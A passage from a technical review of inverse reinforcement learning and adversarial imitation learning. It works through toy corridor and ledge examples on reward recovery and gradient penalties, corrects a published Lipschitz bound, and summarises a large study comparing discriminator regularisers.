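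A critic that receives only positions also has no information about their order, so it cannot distinguish the expert from an agent that visits the same positions by walking from 4 to 0. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes a fix called TemporalOT, which compares short runs of consecutive states and pairs only states that occur at similar times. A simpler option is to give the critic the current and next states together, which at least shows the direction of each step.

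### A dead end that separates two rewards

In the open corridor, the rewards "minus the distance to the goal" and "1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere" have the same optimal policy, which is to walk to the goal and stay. But they are not shaped versions of each other. Both depend only on the current state, so a potential that turned one into the other would have to give the same value to every state the agent can reach in one step from a given state. An agent at distance 1 can move to distance 0, 1 or 2, so the potential must be equal at all three, and repeating the argument makes it constant along the whole corridor. A constant potential only shifts the reward by a constant. These two rewards differ by more than a constant, because minus distance falls from −1 to −2 between distances 1 and 2 while the goal reward stays at 0. The recovery theorem for AIRL from Fu and colleagues relies on the same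 way of linking states.

A change to the building brings out the difference. Put the agent in a dead end, with a wall between it and the goal, at a straight-line distance of 1. The only way out is a detour of $n$ steps at distance 5. From the next step on, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are:

- Minus distance: $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$ for staying, and $-5(1-0.99^n)/(1-0.99) = -500(1 - 0.99^n)$ for leaving.
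- Goal reward: 0 for staying, and $0.99^n/(1-0.99) = 100 \times 0.99^n$ for leaving.

Under minus distance, leaving is better only if $0.99^n > 0.8$, so $n$ can be at most 22. A detour of 22 steps returns $-99.2$, and one of 23 steps returns $-103.2$. Under the goal reward, leaving is better for a detour of any length, since even one of 100 steps returns 36.6. The limit under minus distance depends heavily on the discount factor, and is 2 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 223 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

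If the expert's true reward was 1 at the goal, a learner that recovered minus the distance to the goal would pass a retraining test in the open corridor but fail in the new building. If the true reward was minus the distance, staying in the dead end would be correct. Demonstrations of an agent walking straight to the goal can't distinguish the two rewards unless the randomness in its actions reveals the size of the reward differences.

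Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on a 10 × 10 grid with the goal inside a room and the agent outside it. The agent's reward was minus its straight-line distance to the goal, and it did not reach the goal even with up to five times as much experience as their own method had. Their discount factor was also 0.99, and on such a small grid the way round may be short enough that the distance reward favours taking it, so the failure may come partly from poor exploration.

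We can use the distance safely by making minus distance the potential in a shaping term and adding that term to the goal reward. In the dead end, this adds exactly 1 to both the return from staying and the return from leaving, so the choice does not change. Durugkar and colleagues mention this option, but their experiments use the critic directly as the reward.

### The ledge

Now let the true reward drop by 10 across a gap of 0.1, so that its Lipschitz constant is at least 100. A learned reward with Lipschitz constant $L$ can fall by at most $0.1L$ across the same gap. The remaining $10 - 0.1L$ has to appear as error on one side or the other, and splitting it evenly makes the larger error as small as possible:

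$$\text{largest error} \ge \frac{10 - 0.1L}{2}.$$

At $L = 1$ this is 4.95. Adding a constant to the learned reward does not help, since it moves both sides together.

The consequences depend on what the agent gains by crossing. Suppose it incurs the drop in reward once, and a shortcut on the far side is worth 0.5. Under the true reward, crossing changes the return by $0.5 - 10 = -9.5$. Under a learned reward with $L = 1$, the change is at least $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, so the agent crosses. More data cannot fix this, because the limit rules out any reward under which crossing lowers the return. For a gain of this size, $L$ must exceed 5 to give the right decision, but it does not need to reach 100.

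A gradient penalty does not impose a hard limit, but it makes the drop expensive. The cheapest way to fall by 10 across the gap is at a steady slope of 100. The squared slope is then 10,000, and over a width of 0.1 it adds up to $10^2/0.1 = 1{,}000$. Multiplying by the density of sampled points in the gap gives the average charge, before the penalty weight:

| Where the penalty samples | Share of samples in the gap | Average charge for the drop |
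|---|---|---|
| The expert's states, all on the safe side | 0% | 0 |
| Uniformly along a corridor of length 10 | 1% | 100 |
| On a line from 1 before the gap to 1 beyond it | 4.8% | 476 |

For comparison, a reward equal to minus the distance to a goal has a penalty of about 1 under any of these schemes. A penalty that barely affects a gentle slope can therefore strongly suppress a ledge.

We can calculate how much of the drop a Wasserstein critic keeps. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of time the learner spends beyond the ledge, where the expert never goes. A drop of size $D$ widens the margin between expert and learner by $\delta D$. With uniform sampling along the corridor and a zero-centred penalty of weight 0.1, the drop adds a penalty of $0.1 \times 0.1 \times D^2/0.1 = 0.1D^2$. The difference $\delta D - 0.1D^2$ is largest at $D = 5\delta$. While the learner spends 20% of its time beyond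 the ledge, the drop is 1. Once the learner mostly stays away and $\delta$ is 2%, the drop is 0.1, too little to outweigh the shortcut's gain of 0.5.

So a penalised critic can train its own learner to avoid the ledge and then lose the reward signal it used to do so. A new agent trained on the frozen critic would have only the remaining slope to learn from. AIRL is less exposed to this because its $f$ can still hold the expert's preferences when the learner matches the expert, but a penalty on $f$ would also tend to flatten the drop at the ledge.

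### Shrinking the whole reward

One reply is that the scale of the reward does not matter. Dividing the true reward by 100 reduces the drop to 0.1, the value of the shortcut to 0.005, and the slope to 1. The scaled reward satisfies the limit and has exactly the same optimal policy.

But shrinking the reward changes the behaviour of an agent that also earns an entropy bonus. Such an agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where $Q$ is the value of the action and the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the agent is. If we treat the ledge as a single choice with $\tau = 1$, an agent with the true reward crosses with probability $1/(1 + e^{9.5})$, or about once in 13,000 visits. With the shrunken reward it crosses with probability $1/(1 + e^{0.095})$, which is 48%. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 restores the original behaviour, but the experimenter must know how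 much the reward has shrunk to choose that temperature.

Maximum-entropy IRL cannot freely rescale the reward during learning, because it fixes the temperature and infers the reward's scale from how often the expert makes mistakes. If the reward shrank, the model would predict too many crossings for an expert who almost never crosses. A gradient penalty also shrinks the reward unevenly. Flattening the ledge reduces the penalty far more than flattening a gentle slope elsewhere, and this distorts the comparison between the drop and the shortcut.

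### Moving the penalty

If the gradient is penalised only at the expert's states, the drop adds nothing to the penalty, as the table shows. The maze experiments use this scheme, and it suits the ledge better than sampling between expert and learner. But it leaves the reward unrestrained where a retrained agent may go. It also doesn't favour a drop of 10 over a drop of 1, so the size of the drop has to come from the demonstrations or from the learner's own visits to the far side.

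Sampling on lines between expert and learner is a problem here. Once the learner has crossed the gap, every line from a point on the safe side to a point on the far side runs through it. If the learner never crosses, no line does, and the penalty does not constrain the reward at the ledge.

The theory only partly justifies sampling on such lines. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* proves that an optimal critic has slope 1 along lines between points matched by the pairing with the smallest average distance, but in practice the method pairs points at random. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) argues that random pairs very probably fall outside that pairing, so the proof does not apply to them. For this reason, according to *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective*, the method does not necessarily estimate the Wasserstein distance.

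Suppose the expert divides its time equally between positions 0 and 10 of the corridor, and the learner between 1 and 9. The pairing with the shortest total distance joins 0 with 1 and 10 with 9, so an optimal critic can be 0 at the expert's positions and −1 at the learner's. Between 1 and 9 it could stay flat at −1. But random pairing also draws lines from 0 to 9 and from 1 to 10, so a two-sided penalty penalizes the flat stretch. A critic that climbs from −1 at position 1 to 3 at position 5 and then descends to −1 at position 9 is just as optimal and avoids this penalty except at the kinks. Its highest reward is in the middle of the corridor, where neither agent ever went. A valley of the same depth would avoid the penalty equally well, so the objective doesn't favor either shape.

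### Measuring distance in other coordinates

If we measure distance in centimetres instead of metres, a gap of 0.1 becomes a gap of 10, and a limit of $L = 1$ allows the whole drop in reward. It also allows false ledges of the same height everywhere else. A distance measure that stretches space only where the reward changes quickly would help. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names a poor choice of distance and weak alignment in time as the two main reasons transport methods produce misleading rewards.

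Durugkar and colleagues replace straight-line distance with the expected number of steps to the goal. Their critic is smooth in this sense if its value changes by at most 1 per step, and they penalise

$$\max\big(|f(s) - f(s')| - 1,\; 0\big)^2$$

on transitions the agent has actually made. This solves the dead end. The agent there is $n$ steps from the goal, and every step of the detour brings it closer, so leaving is better at any $n$. On a grid where walking off one edge brings the agent back at the opposite edge, their critic followed the real connections. A critic with the ordinary gradient penalty treated the two edges as far apart.

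It does not solve the problem at the ledge, because stepping off takes one step, so a drop of 10 incurs a penalty of $(10-1)^2 = 81$. This is partly because the penalty uses the absolute value of the change, which treats drops and rises alike. Step counts can be asymmetric, since falling is quick and climbing back may be slow or impossible. For asymmetric distances, duality limits only how far the critic may rise along a route, so the drop could be as large as the number of steps needed to climb back. Penalising only rises would allow the full drop wherever climbing back takes at least 10 steps.

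In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) learn the coordinates instead. They argue that a gradient penalty ties Wasserstein imitation to straight-line distance in whatever coordinates the critic receives. So before imitation begins, they train a network on random movement to predict which states an agent will pass through on its way to various goals. The network turns each state into a vector, with similar vectors for states that have similar futures. They then freeze the network and train the critic on these vectors with an ordinary gradient penalty.

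The learned coordinates helped most when the agent started somewhere unfamiliar. In a medium-sized maze with no noise in the starting position, the normalised score was 144.59 with them and 117.91 without. When Yang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the scores were 143.42 with them and −17.00 without. Across four simulated robots, the coordinates raised the average score from 74.36 to 99.07, although they made almost no difference on the one-legged hopper. But they lowered the average score of another Wasserstein method, WDAIL, from 89.92 to 53.04 in the same group's tests.

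These scores measure the policy trained alongside the reward. Yang and colleagues plot the learned reward in a small maze, where it follows the walls better, so their evidence is mainly about walls. They don't report how far the learned reward is from the true one, or any retraining of a policy with the learned reward frozen.

A ledge is a harder case. If the fall is irreversible, the states on either side have very different futures, and the learned coordinates could separate them, provided the random data included some falls. But if the ledge is just the edge of a flower bed, stepping over it doesn't change where the agent can go next, so a measure based only on movement wouldn't add distance between the two sides, however much the demonstrator cares about the flowers.

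### Choosing one reward without flattening it

Smoothing is attractive partly because behaviour leaves many rewards possible and something has to choose among them. Two papers from 2025 make the choice by other means. Both start from the expert's action probabilities $\pi_E$. With the temperature set to 1, the rewards that explain those probabilities are exactly

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + c(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[c(s')],$$

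where $c$ can be any function of the state. At the ledge, $\log \pi_E$ is about −9.5 for crossing and almost 0 for staying. Changing $c$ moves some of that difference between the immediate reward and the value of the states beyond, but the total disadvantage of crossing is 9.5 for every choice of $c$. A rule that only picks $c$ cannot erase the ledge.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) requires the user to fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing, or the average reward over all actions, to zero. One such condition per state leaves a single reward function, which the method finds by estimating the expert's policy and then solving a linear equation for the values.

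If the user's condition is wrong, the recovered reward will be wrong too. Suppose the true reward in the corridor is minus distance and the user declares that standing still is worth zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition forces $c(s) = 100\,d(s)$, where $d(s)$ is the distance to the goal. The recovered reward is then 99 for every step towards the goal and −99 for every step away. This reward explains the demonstrations perfectly, but, as with the bricked-up door, an agent pushing against a newly built wall would still earn 99 each time. According to the paper, $\log \pi_E$ alone is enough for comparing policies under the same dynamics and discount factor. Exact recovery matters only when the dynamics or discount factor changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward.

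In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) don't require the user to supply such a condition. They pick the compatible reward with the smallest mean square over the states and actions the expert visits. This reward is unique, but they present it as a standard representative of the compatible rewards, not as the expert's true reward.

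They use smoothness differently. They assume that the action values are smooth to bound how fast the estimate improves with more data, and a steeper function weakens this bound without changing the target. For one-dimensional functions with bounded slope, raising the assumed bound on size and slope from 1 to 100 multiplies the main term of the squared-error bound by about 22. The estimate still converges to a reward with the full ledge as the data grows, whereas a hard limit on the slope leaves an error at any sample size.

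This approach is least reliable for rare actions. An expert who crosses once in 13,000 visits will probably never cross in a small set of demonstrations, so the estimate of $\log \pi_E$ there is guesswork. Belomestny and colleagues' guarantees require every candidate policy to give each action some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.001, $\log \pi$ can't fall below −6.9, and the estimated ledge is too shallow again.

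AIRL selects a reward by requiring it to depend only on the state, but *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the method fails in some environments that meet Fu and colleagues' condition.

Smoothness can also select the reward, if it chooses only among equivalent rewards. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, take a finished reward and search for the potential that makes it either change least from one time step to the next or as sparse as possible. Because they only add potential shaping, the optimal policy stays the same under any dynamics. They disguised a reward of 1 at the goal by adding shaping based on distance, and both searches recovered something close to the original. Neither search could turn a reward of minus distance into the goal reward, because no potential connects the two.

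Jenner and Gleave also tried this on rewards that AIRL had learned in the same small grids. The results still looked very different from the true reward, so Jenner and Gleave conclude that AIRL had learned something other than a shaped version of it. Choosing among equivalent rewards cannot fix that error. A penalty during training might, because it can change which behaviour the reward favours, but for the same reason it can also flatten the ledge.

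## Off-policy imitation: learning that failed without a gradient penalty

The corridor calculations used finished rewards, but an agent that trains alongside its reward must learn from one that keeps changing. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that this reward must be Lipschitz if the policy learns from stored experience. On simulated robots, their agents learned almost nothing without a gradient penalty and came close to the expert's score with one.

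### How a spike in the reward reaches the policy

An on-policy method updates the policy only with data the current policy has just collected, while an off-policy method also reuses earlier experience stored in a replay buffer. Blondé and colleagues studied an off-policy version of GAIL called SAM (Sample-efficient Adversarial Mimic). They report that SAM and a similar method released at the same time need up to a hundred times less interaction with the environment than GAIL. Reusing data from old policies introduces some error, but *Provably Efficient Off-policy Adversarial Imitation Learning With Convergence Guarantees* concludes from a theoretical analysis that the benefit of more data outweighs this error.

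SAM trains three networks. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ distinguishes the expert's data from the replay buffer, which holds data from many past policies. Its output is high for expert data, and the reward is $-\log(1-D)$. The critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy $\mu(s)$ outputs a single action and improves by following the gradient of $Q$ with respect to that action.

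The critic learns by bootstrapping, which means that its training target contains its own estimate for the next state. In the simplest form the target is

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s', \mu(s')).$$

Learning becomes difficult when the discriminator overfits. Suppose it outputs 0.99 at a demonstrated state-action pair and 0.01 at an almost identical pair. The rewards are then 4.6 and 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that leads to the demonstrated pair gets a target about 4.5 higher than one that leads to the other pair, so the spike in the reward becomes a spike in $Q$. The policy may settle on such a spike, or the flat region around it may give the policy no useful slope to follow. The spikes also move because the discriminator keeps training.

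Blondé and colleagues blame bootstrapping in particular. They argue that if the critic learned from complete returns instead, the other rewards in the episode would dilute a single spike. This is only part of an explanation, because both methods estimate the same expected return, and either can learn a spike in it. Bootstrapping adds feedback, since an error in $Q$ enters the next target and can spread from there.

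Blondé and colleagues tried rescaling by normalising the returns and by using Pop-Art, a method that adapts to rewards of changing size. Neither improved on the base method, and both did worse in two of the tasks. They attribute this to the running averages behind these methods going out of date as the reward changes.

### Runs with and without the penalty

The experiments used six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The easiest is an inverted double pendulum, with 11 state coordinates and one action coordinate. The others are robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant, and a Humanoid with 376 state coordinates and 17 action coordinates. Every method received the same 10 demonstrations of about 1,000 steps each. Blondé and colleagues kept only every twentieth step, leaving about 500 state-action pairs for the discriminator to memorise.

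The researchers ran each method with five base seeds, and each run used 16 parallel workers that averaged their gradients. The workers held identical parameters throughout, so each method had five independent runs, although the researchers count 80 seeds.

The penalty was the two-sided one, applied to $D$ with a target slope of 1 and a weight of 10, at points on lines between expert and replayed data. The comparison came out as follows:

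| Discriminator training | Return |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Barely any |
| Spectral normalisation | Slightly better |
| Spectral normalisation and label smoothing | Considerably better, still far below the expert |
| Gradient penalty | Near the expert |
| Gradient penalty and label smoothing | Barely any further gain |

Label smoothing replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2 to make the discriminator less likely to become overconfident. The gradient penalty made a large difference in every task except the pendulum.

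All of these runs, including the failures, also used target policy smoothing, which adds a little noise to the next action when computing the critic's target. Blondé and colleagues show that for small noise this amounts to penalising the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action. They infer from the failures without a gradient penalty that a smooth critic is not enough and that the reward itself has to be smooth. This inference goes a little too far, because target policy smoothing does not penalise the slope of $Q$ with respect to the state. A critic smoothed with respect to both state and action might have worked even with a spiky reward.

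They also tried two other ways of learning the reward. Random expert distillation trains the reward on the demonstrations beforehand, then keeps it fixed so it cannot overfit further as the policy learns. Its agents learned to stay upright until the time limit but then stopped improving, because once they roughly resembled the expert, they got nearly the same reward whatever they did. A discriminator objective that treats the learner's data as unlabelled, rather than as negative examples, also fell short in every task. On Hopper, it levelled off at a return of about 1,000, compared with 4,112 for the expert.

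On-policy GAIL agents reached peak performance without the penalty, and on Ant and HalfCheetah they reached it sooner that way. On Hopper, Walker2d and especially Humanoid, the penalty still sped up learning. Blondé and colleagues take the contrast with SAM as some support for their account of bootstrapping. However, moving from SAM to on-policy GAIL also removes the replay buffer and replaces the deterministic policy with a stochastic one, and either change could explain the difference too.

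Blondé and colleagues claim that a gradient penalty is necessary, but they limit this claim to their own computational setting, which is narrower than their paper's title suggests. A later study of more than 500,000 trained agents found that ordinary regularisers can often do as well as a gradient penalty.

### Where to penalise, and how strongly

Blondé and colleagues compared three places to apply the penalty: on lines between expert and replayed data, around the expert's data (the DRAGAN scheme), and around the replayed data. All three closed much of the gap to the expert, but applying it on the lines generally gave the highest and steadiest returns.

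They suggest that a penalty on these lines makes the reward rise gradually from where the learner is to where the expert is. The lines shorten as the two get closer, so the penalty concentrates on the remaining region between them. The other two schemes keep spreading their points just as widely.

The comparison does not fairly test penalties applied only near the expert. The added noise had a standard deviation of about 3.2 (a variance of 10), while the simulator's observations ranged only from −5 to 5. Both schemes therefore sampled much of the space, which Blondé and colleagues think is also why the two performed so similarly.

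To see whether the penalty did what it was supposed to do, they measured how steep $D$ was at the states and actions of the learned policy, using the score

$$\exp\!\big(-\max(0,\ \|\nabla D\| - 1)^2\big).$$

The score is 1 if the slope is within the limit, about 0.37 if the slope is 2, and about 0.02 if it is 3. Without a penalty, the score stayed near 0. With noise-based sampling it settled between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the task, and with sampling on lines it was close to 1. Raising the penalty weight from 0.001 to 10 increased the score in every task, and at 10 the policy always stayed within the limit.

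Settings with higher scores also had higher returns. Blondé and colleagues read this as evidence that smoothness predicts good imitation. It is weaker evidence that smoothness causes good imitation, because the penalty's weight and location directly affect the score and may also affect the return other than through smoothness, for example by keeping the discriminator from becoming too confident.

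The target slope mattered too. A zero-centred penalty worked badly unless its weight was very small, which fits the small weights that Peng and colleagues chose for their mazes. But with a target of 1, small weights did worse than large ones.

The one-sided penalty gave about the same results as the two-sided one, whose target is often impossible to meet. $D$ lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot rise with slope 1 for more than one unit of distance. Between two samples 6 units apart, a steady rise has a slope of at most 1/6, so the two-sided penalty adds at least $10 \times (5/6)^2 \approx 6.9$ to the loss, while the one-sided penalty adds nothing. Since both worked, the benefit appears to come from limiting steep slopes, as Blondé and colleagues also conclude.

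### From a smooth reward to a smooth value

A smooth reward could help in two ways: directly, or by making the value function smooth and so easier for the critic to learn. Blondé and colleagues support the second with a theorem. They assume deterministic dynamics, $s' = f(s,a)$, and a deterministic policy $\mu$. Let $\delta$ be the Lipschitz constant of the reward. Let $A$ be an upper limit on the norm of the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$, and $B$ the same for $\mu$. Over an infinite horizon, their bound on the slope of the true value function is

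$$\|\nabla Q\| \le \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma^2 C}}, \qquad C = A^2 \max(1, B^2), \qquad \gamma^2 C < 1.$$

This bound is wrong, as a very simple system shows. Let the state be a single number that never changes, let the policy always take the same action, and let the reward equal the state. Then $\delta = 1$, $A = 1$, $B = 0$ and $C = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is

$$Q = s + 0.9s + 0.81s + \dots = 10s,$$

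so its slope is 10. The theorem puts the slope at no more than $1/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.29$.

$\nabla Q$ is a sum of discounted gradients, one for each future reward. The proof mistakenly replaces the squared norm of this sum with the sum of the squared norms, which drops the cross terms. After two steps of the example, the slope is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ and its square is 3.61, but the proof's bound is only $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$.

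The same mistake occurs earlier in the proof. A change in the current state alters the next reward in two ways, through the next state and through the action the policy takes there. The proof again squares these two effects separately, which is why $C$ contains $\max(1, B^2)$.

To correct the bound, we can follow the state and action together. One step turns $(s,a)$ into $\big(f(s,a),\ \mu(f(s,a))\big)$. The squared norm of the derivative of this map is at most

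$$A^2 + A^2B^2 = A^2(1 + B^2) = C'.$$

A small change in the state and action therefore grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt{C'}$ per step, and the reward $k$ steps later has a slope of at most $\delta (\sqrt{C'})^k$. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

$$\|\nabla Q\| \le \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \delta\, (\sqrt{C'})^k = \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma\sqrt{C'}}, \qquad \text{provided } \gamma\sqrt{C'} < 1.$$

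In the example $C' = 1$, and the corrected bound is exactly 10.

Because of the second mistake, the published condition can hold even when the value function has no finite slope. This happens with the dynamics $s' = 0.7s + 0.7a$ and the policy $a = s$. Each step multiplies the state by 1.4, and a discount factor of 0.9 is too weak to offset that growth, so the slope of $Q$ grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. The condition still holds because $\gamma^2 C = 0.81 \times 0.98 \approx 0.79$, which is below 1.

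| System (reward equal to $s$, $\gamma = 0.9$) | True slope of $Q$ | Published bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s' = s$, constant action | 10 | 2.29 | 10 |
| $s' = 0.7s + 0.7a$, action equal to $s$ | Infinite | 2.20 | Does not apply, since $\gamma\sqrt{C'} = 1.26$ |

Over a finite horizon of $n$ steps, the borderline case $\gamma\sqrt{C'} = 1$ gives $\delta n$, while the published theorem gives $\delta\sqrt{n}$ in its own borderline case. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the first is about 32 times the second.

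The corrected formula has the same shape as results from the study of decision processes with Lipschitz rewards and dynamics. Chaudhary and Ravindran (2021), in *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies*, extend an older theorem of this kind to continuous states and actions. If the cost has Lipschitz constant $L_c$, the dynamics have constant $L_p$, and $\gamma L_p < 1$, then the optimal value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most

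$$\frac{L_c}{1 - \gamma L_p}.$$

For the state that never changes, this is also 10. The policy's slope does not appear because the theorem covers only optimal behaviour. In the second system, the optimal policy pushes as hard as it can in every state, so a change in the state is multiplied by 0.7 at each step. The slope is then $1/(1-0.63) \approx 2.7$, as the formula predicts. The version with $B$ is the relevant one for SAM because a critic in training has to estimate the value of the current policy, which may be far from optimal.

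Even after the correction, a Lipschitz reward still gives a Lipschitz value function if the dynamics and the policy do not amplify small changes too much. This result may not apply to the robots, however, because Blondé and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a state with 11 coordinates, like Hopper's, even dynamics that leave the state unchanged have a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is too large for either the published condition or the corrected one to hold.

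The corrected derivation also works with the largest singular value as the norm, which is 1 for dynamics that leave the state unchanged. Even then, $\gamma = 0.99$ requires $B$ to be below about 0.14, so a unit change in the state could shift the action by at most about 0.14. A robot catching its balance will probably react more strongly. Blondé and colleagues note that their bound can explode when the dynamics or the policy are steep, an effect they call compounding variations. The theorem offers a plausible reason for the penalty to help, but it doesn't guarantee a smooth value function in the tasks where they tested it.

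The paper also builds another method on the theorem, one that multiplies the reward by a factor between 0 and 1. This shrinks the bound by the same factor, and the paper calls the result provably more robust. But a constant factor only rescales the reward and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### A smooth discriminator can give a steep reward

The theorem assumes a smooth reward, but the penalty acts on $D$. The two are related by

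$$\nabla\big(-\log(1-D)\big) = \frac{\nabla D}{1-D}.$$

Where $D$ is near 0, the reward is about as steep as the discriminator. At $D = 0.5$ it is twice as steep, and at $D = 0.99$ it is a hundred times as steep. Blondé and colleagues argue that this added steepness is harmless in practice because $D$ starts near 0 on the learner's data and approaches 0.5 as imitation improves. The reward is therefore smoothest early on, when the learner most needs it to be.

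But the spikes they worry about occur at the expert's data, where $D$ is highest. If $D$ is 0.99 at an expert sample and its slope is at most 1, it can fall to 0.89 over a distance of 0.1. The reward then drops from 4.6 to 2.2, an average slope of 24. This is still better than an unpenalised discriminator, which could drop the reward to almost zero over the same distance.

The alternative reward $\log D$ has the opposite problem. Its slope, $\nabla D / D$, is unbounded as $D$ approaches 0, so it can be extremely steep at the start of training. Blondé and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its poor results. The sign of the reward may also matter. Because $\log D$ is always negative, an agent can limit its total penalty by falling over and ending the episode. When they compared $-\log(1-D)$ with the sum $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which AIRL uses, the sum did much worse, but the gap was smaller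 on HalfCheetah, the only task where the agent cannot end the episode early.

The reward can be limited more directly. $D$ is a sigmoid of the network's raw output $z$, that is, $D = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and so

$$-\log(1-D) = \log(1 + e^{z}).$$

The slope of this function with respect to $z$ is $D$, which is always below 1. The reward is therefore never steeper than $z$, so limiting the slope of $z$ limits the slope of the reward everywhere.

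Spectral normalisation guarantees a Lipschitz reward if it covers every layer and the activation functions have slope at most 1. In that case, the runs with spectral normalisation alone met the theorem's assumption more reliably than the runs with the penalty, yet they performed poorly, which casts doubt on the claim that a Lipschitz reward is sufficient. Spectral normalisation may have made the reward too flat, since multiplying the limits for each layer often overestimates how steep the whole network is. Blondé and colleagues report slope measurements for the gradient penalties and for unpenalised training, but not for spectral normalisation, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

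### Noisy observations

Smoothing can also make the resulting policy less sensitive to errors in its observations. In *On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness*, Memarian and colleagues (2021) trained GAIL with a regulariser that makes the discriminator and the policy locally Lipschitz, meaning that each changes only gradually near a given input. They added noise to the observations at test time. On simulated MuJoCo robots, their policies did significantly better under noise than those from existing adversarial imitation methods. They also report, from both theory and experiments, that a locally Lipschitz discriminator leads to a locally Lipschitz policy even without smoothing the policy directly.

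That last step doesn't always hold. Chaudhary and Ravindran prove a similar result by assuming that the rule for turning values into actions is itself smooth, but choosing the best action is not a smooth rule. For example, if $Q(s,a) = s \times a$ and actions lie between −1 and 1, $Q$ changes gradually, but the best action jumps from −1 to 1 as $s$ passes through zero.

Chaudhary and Ravindran therefore smooth the policy as well as the cost. For each state the policy visits, their method searches for the nearby state where the policy's output differs most, and penalises that difference. They report smoother policies, faster learning and substantially higher returns than the existing method they tested against. Their training is on-policy, so their results agree with the on-policy runs of Blondé and colleagues, where smoothing sped up learning but was not essential.

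### What the returns measure

All of these scores come from policies that trained alongside their rewards. Blondé and colleagues scored the policies with the simulator's own reward, so the near-expert returns are good evidence that the agents learned the tasks, but not evidence about the learned reward. Blondé and colleagues report neither the learned reward's distance to the true reward nor a retraining test.

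If anything, their explanation for why sampling on lines works is a reason to doubt that the learned reward resembles the true one. If the penalty helps by creating a slope from the learner's current position to the expert's, then the shape of the reward depends on where the learner is, as it did for the Wasserstein critic in the corridor.

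## A comparison of discriminator regularisers across 500,000 trained agents

Blondé and colleagues argued that off-policy imitation needs a gradient penalty, but they tested this by removing the penalty from one system with one set of hyperparameters. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) varied more than 50 design choices together and trained over 500,000 agents. Dropout and weight decay, both standard supervised-learning regularisers, often did as well as a gradient penalty. On the easier tasks, agents did very well with no explicit regulariser.

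### Varying many settings at once

An ablation removes one component and leaves everything else unchanged, so it measures how much the system depends on that component at its current settings, not how well the system could do without it after retuning. As an invented example, suppose an unpenalised discriminator scores 0.1 at a high learning rate and 0.9 at a low one, while a penalised discriminator scores 0.9 at both. An ablation at the high rate would show a gain of 0.8 from the penalty, but the gain is zero once the learning rate is tuned for each discriminator.

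Orsini and colleagues therefore drew each setting at random, including the reinforcement learning algorithm, the network sizes, the learning rates, the reward formula and the regulariser. They discarded clearly poor options after a first sweep of over 120,000 agents. The main sweep varied 43 settings across more than 250,000 agents. These agents were all off-policy, which is the case Blondé and colleagues' claim covers.

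The ten tasks used eight simulated environments. Five environments had robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid), and three had a five-fingered hand that aligns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Trained agents supplied demonstrations for all eight environments, and human operators supplied a second set for the door and the hammer, which made two more tasks.

An agent's score was its average return over ten evaluations spread through training, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1. Agents that learn quickly therefore score higher than agents that reach the same final return more slowly. For each regulariser, Orsini and colleagues report the 95th percentile of scores across all the runs that used it. The chance that 13 random configurations all score below this percentile is $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$, so it approximates the best score a designer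 would get from trying about 13 random configurations.

To pick the best attempt, the designer must score each one with the true reward, which a real IRL problem does not provide. On Humanoid in the main sweep, the final score was 0.87 at the 95th percentile but 0.51 at the 90th. For a designer who can't tell good runs from bad ones, the 95th percentile understates the value of a regulariser that works across many settings.

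### The regularisers and their ranking

| Regulariser | What it does to the discriminator | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Penalises slopes on lines between expert and learner data | Weight 1 |
| Spectral normalisation | Divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value | (Fixed at 1 per layer) |
| Dropout | Switches off random inputs and hidden units during training | 50% of inputs, 75% of hidden units |
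| Weight decay | Shrinks every weight slightly at each update | Coefficient 10 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of expert and learner data with blended labels | Blends in all proportions equally |
| Entropy bonus | Favours outputs near one half | Weight 0.03 |
| PUGAIL | Assumes that some of the learner's data is already expert-like | 70% expert-like |

Spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were level with each other and only slightly behind. The order stayed the same when Orsini and colleagues compared each regulariser at its best settings. They had not seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation before.

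They then fixed the other settings at their best values and reran every regulariser with 30 random seeds. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, regularisation added little or nothing. It helped on the harder tasks, where several regularisers usually performed about equally well.

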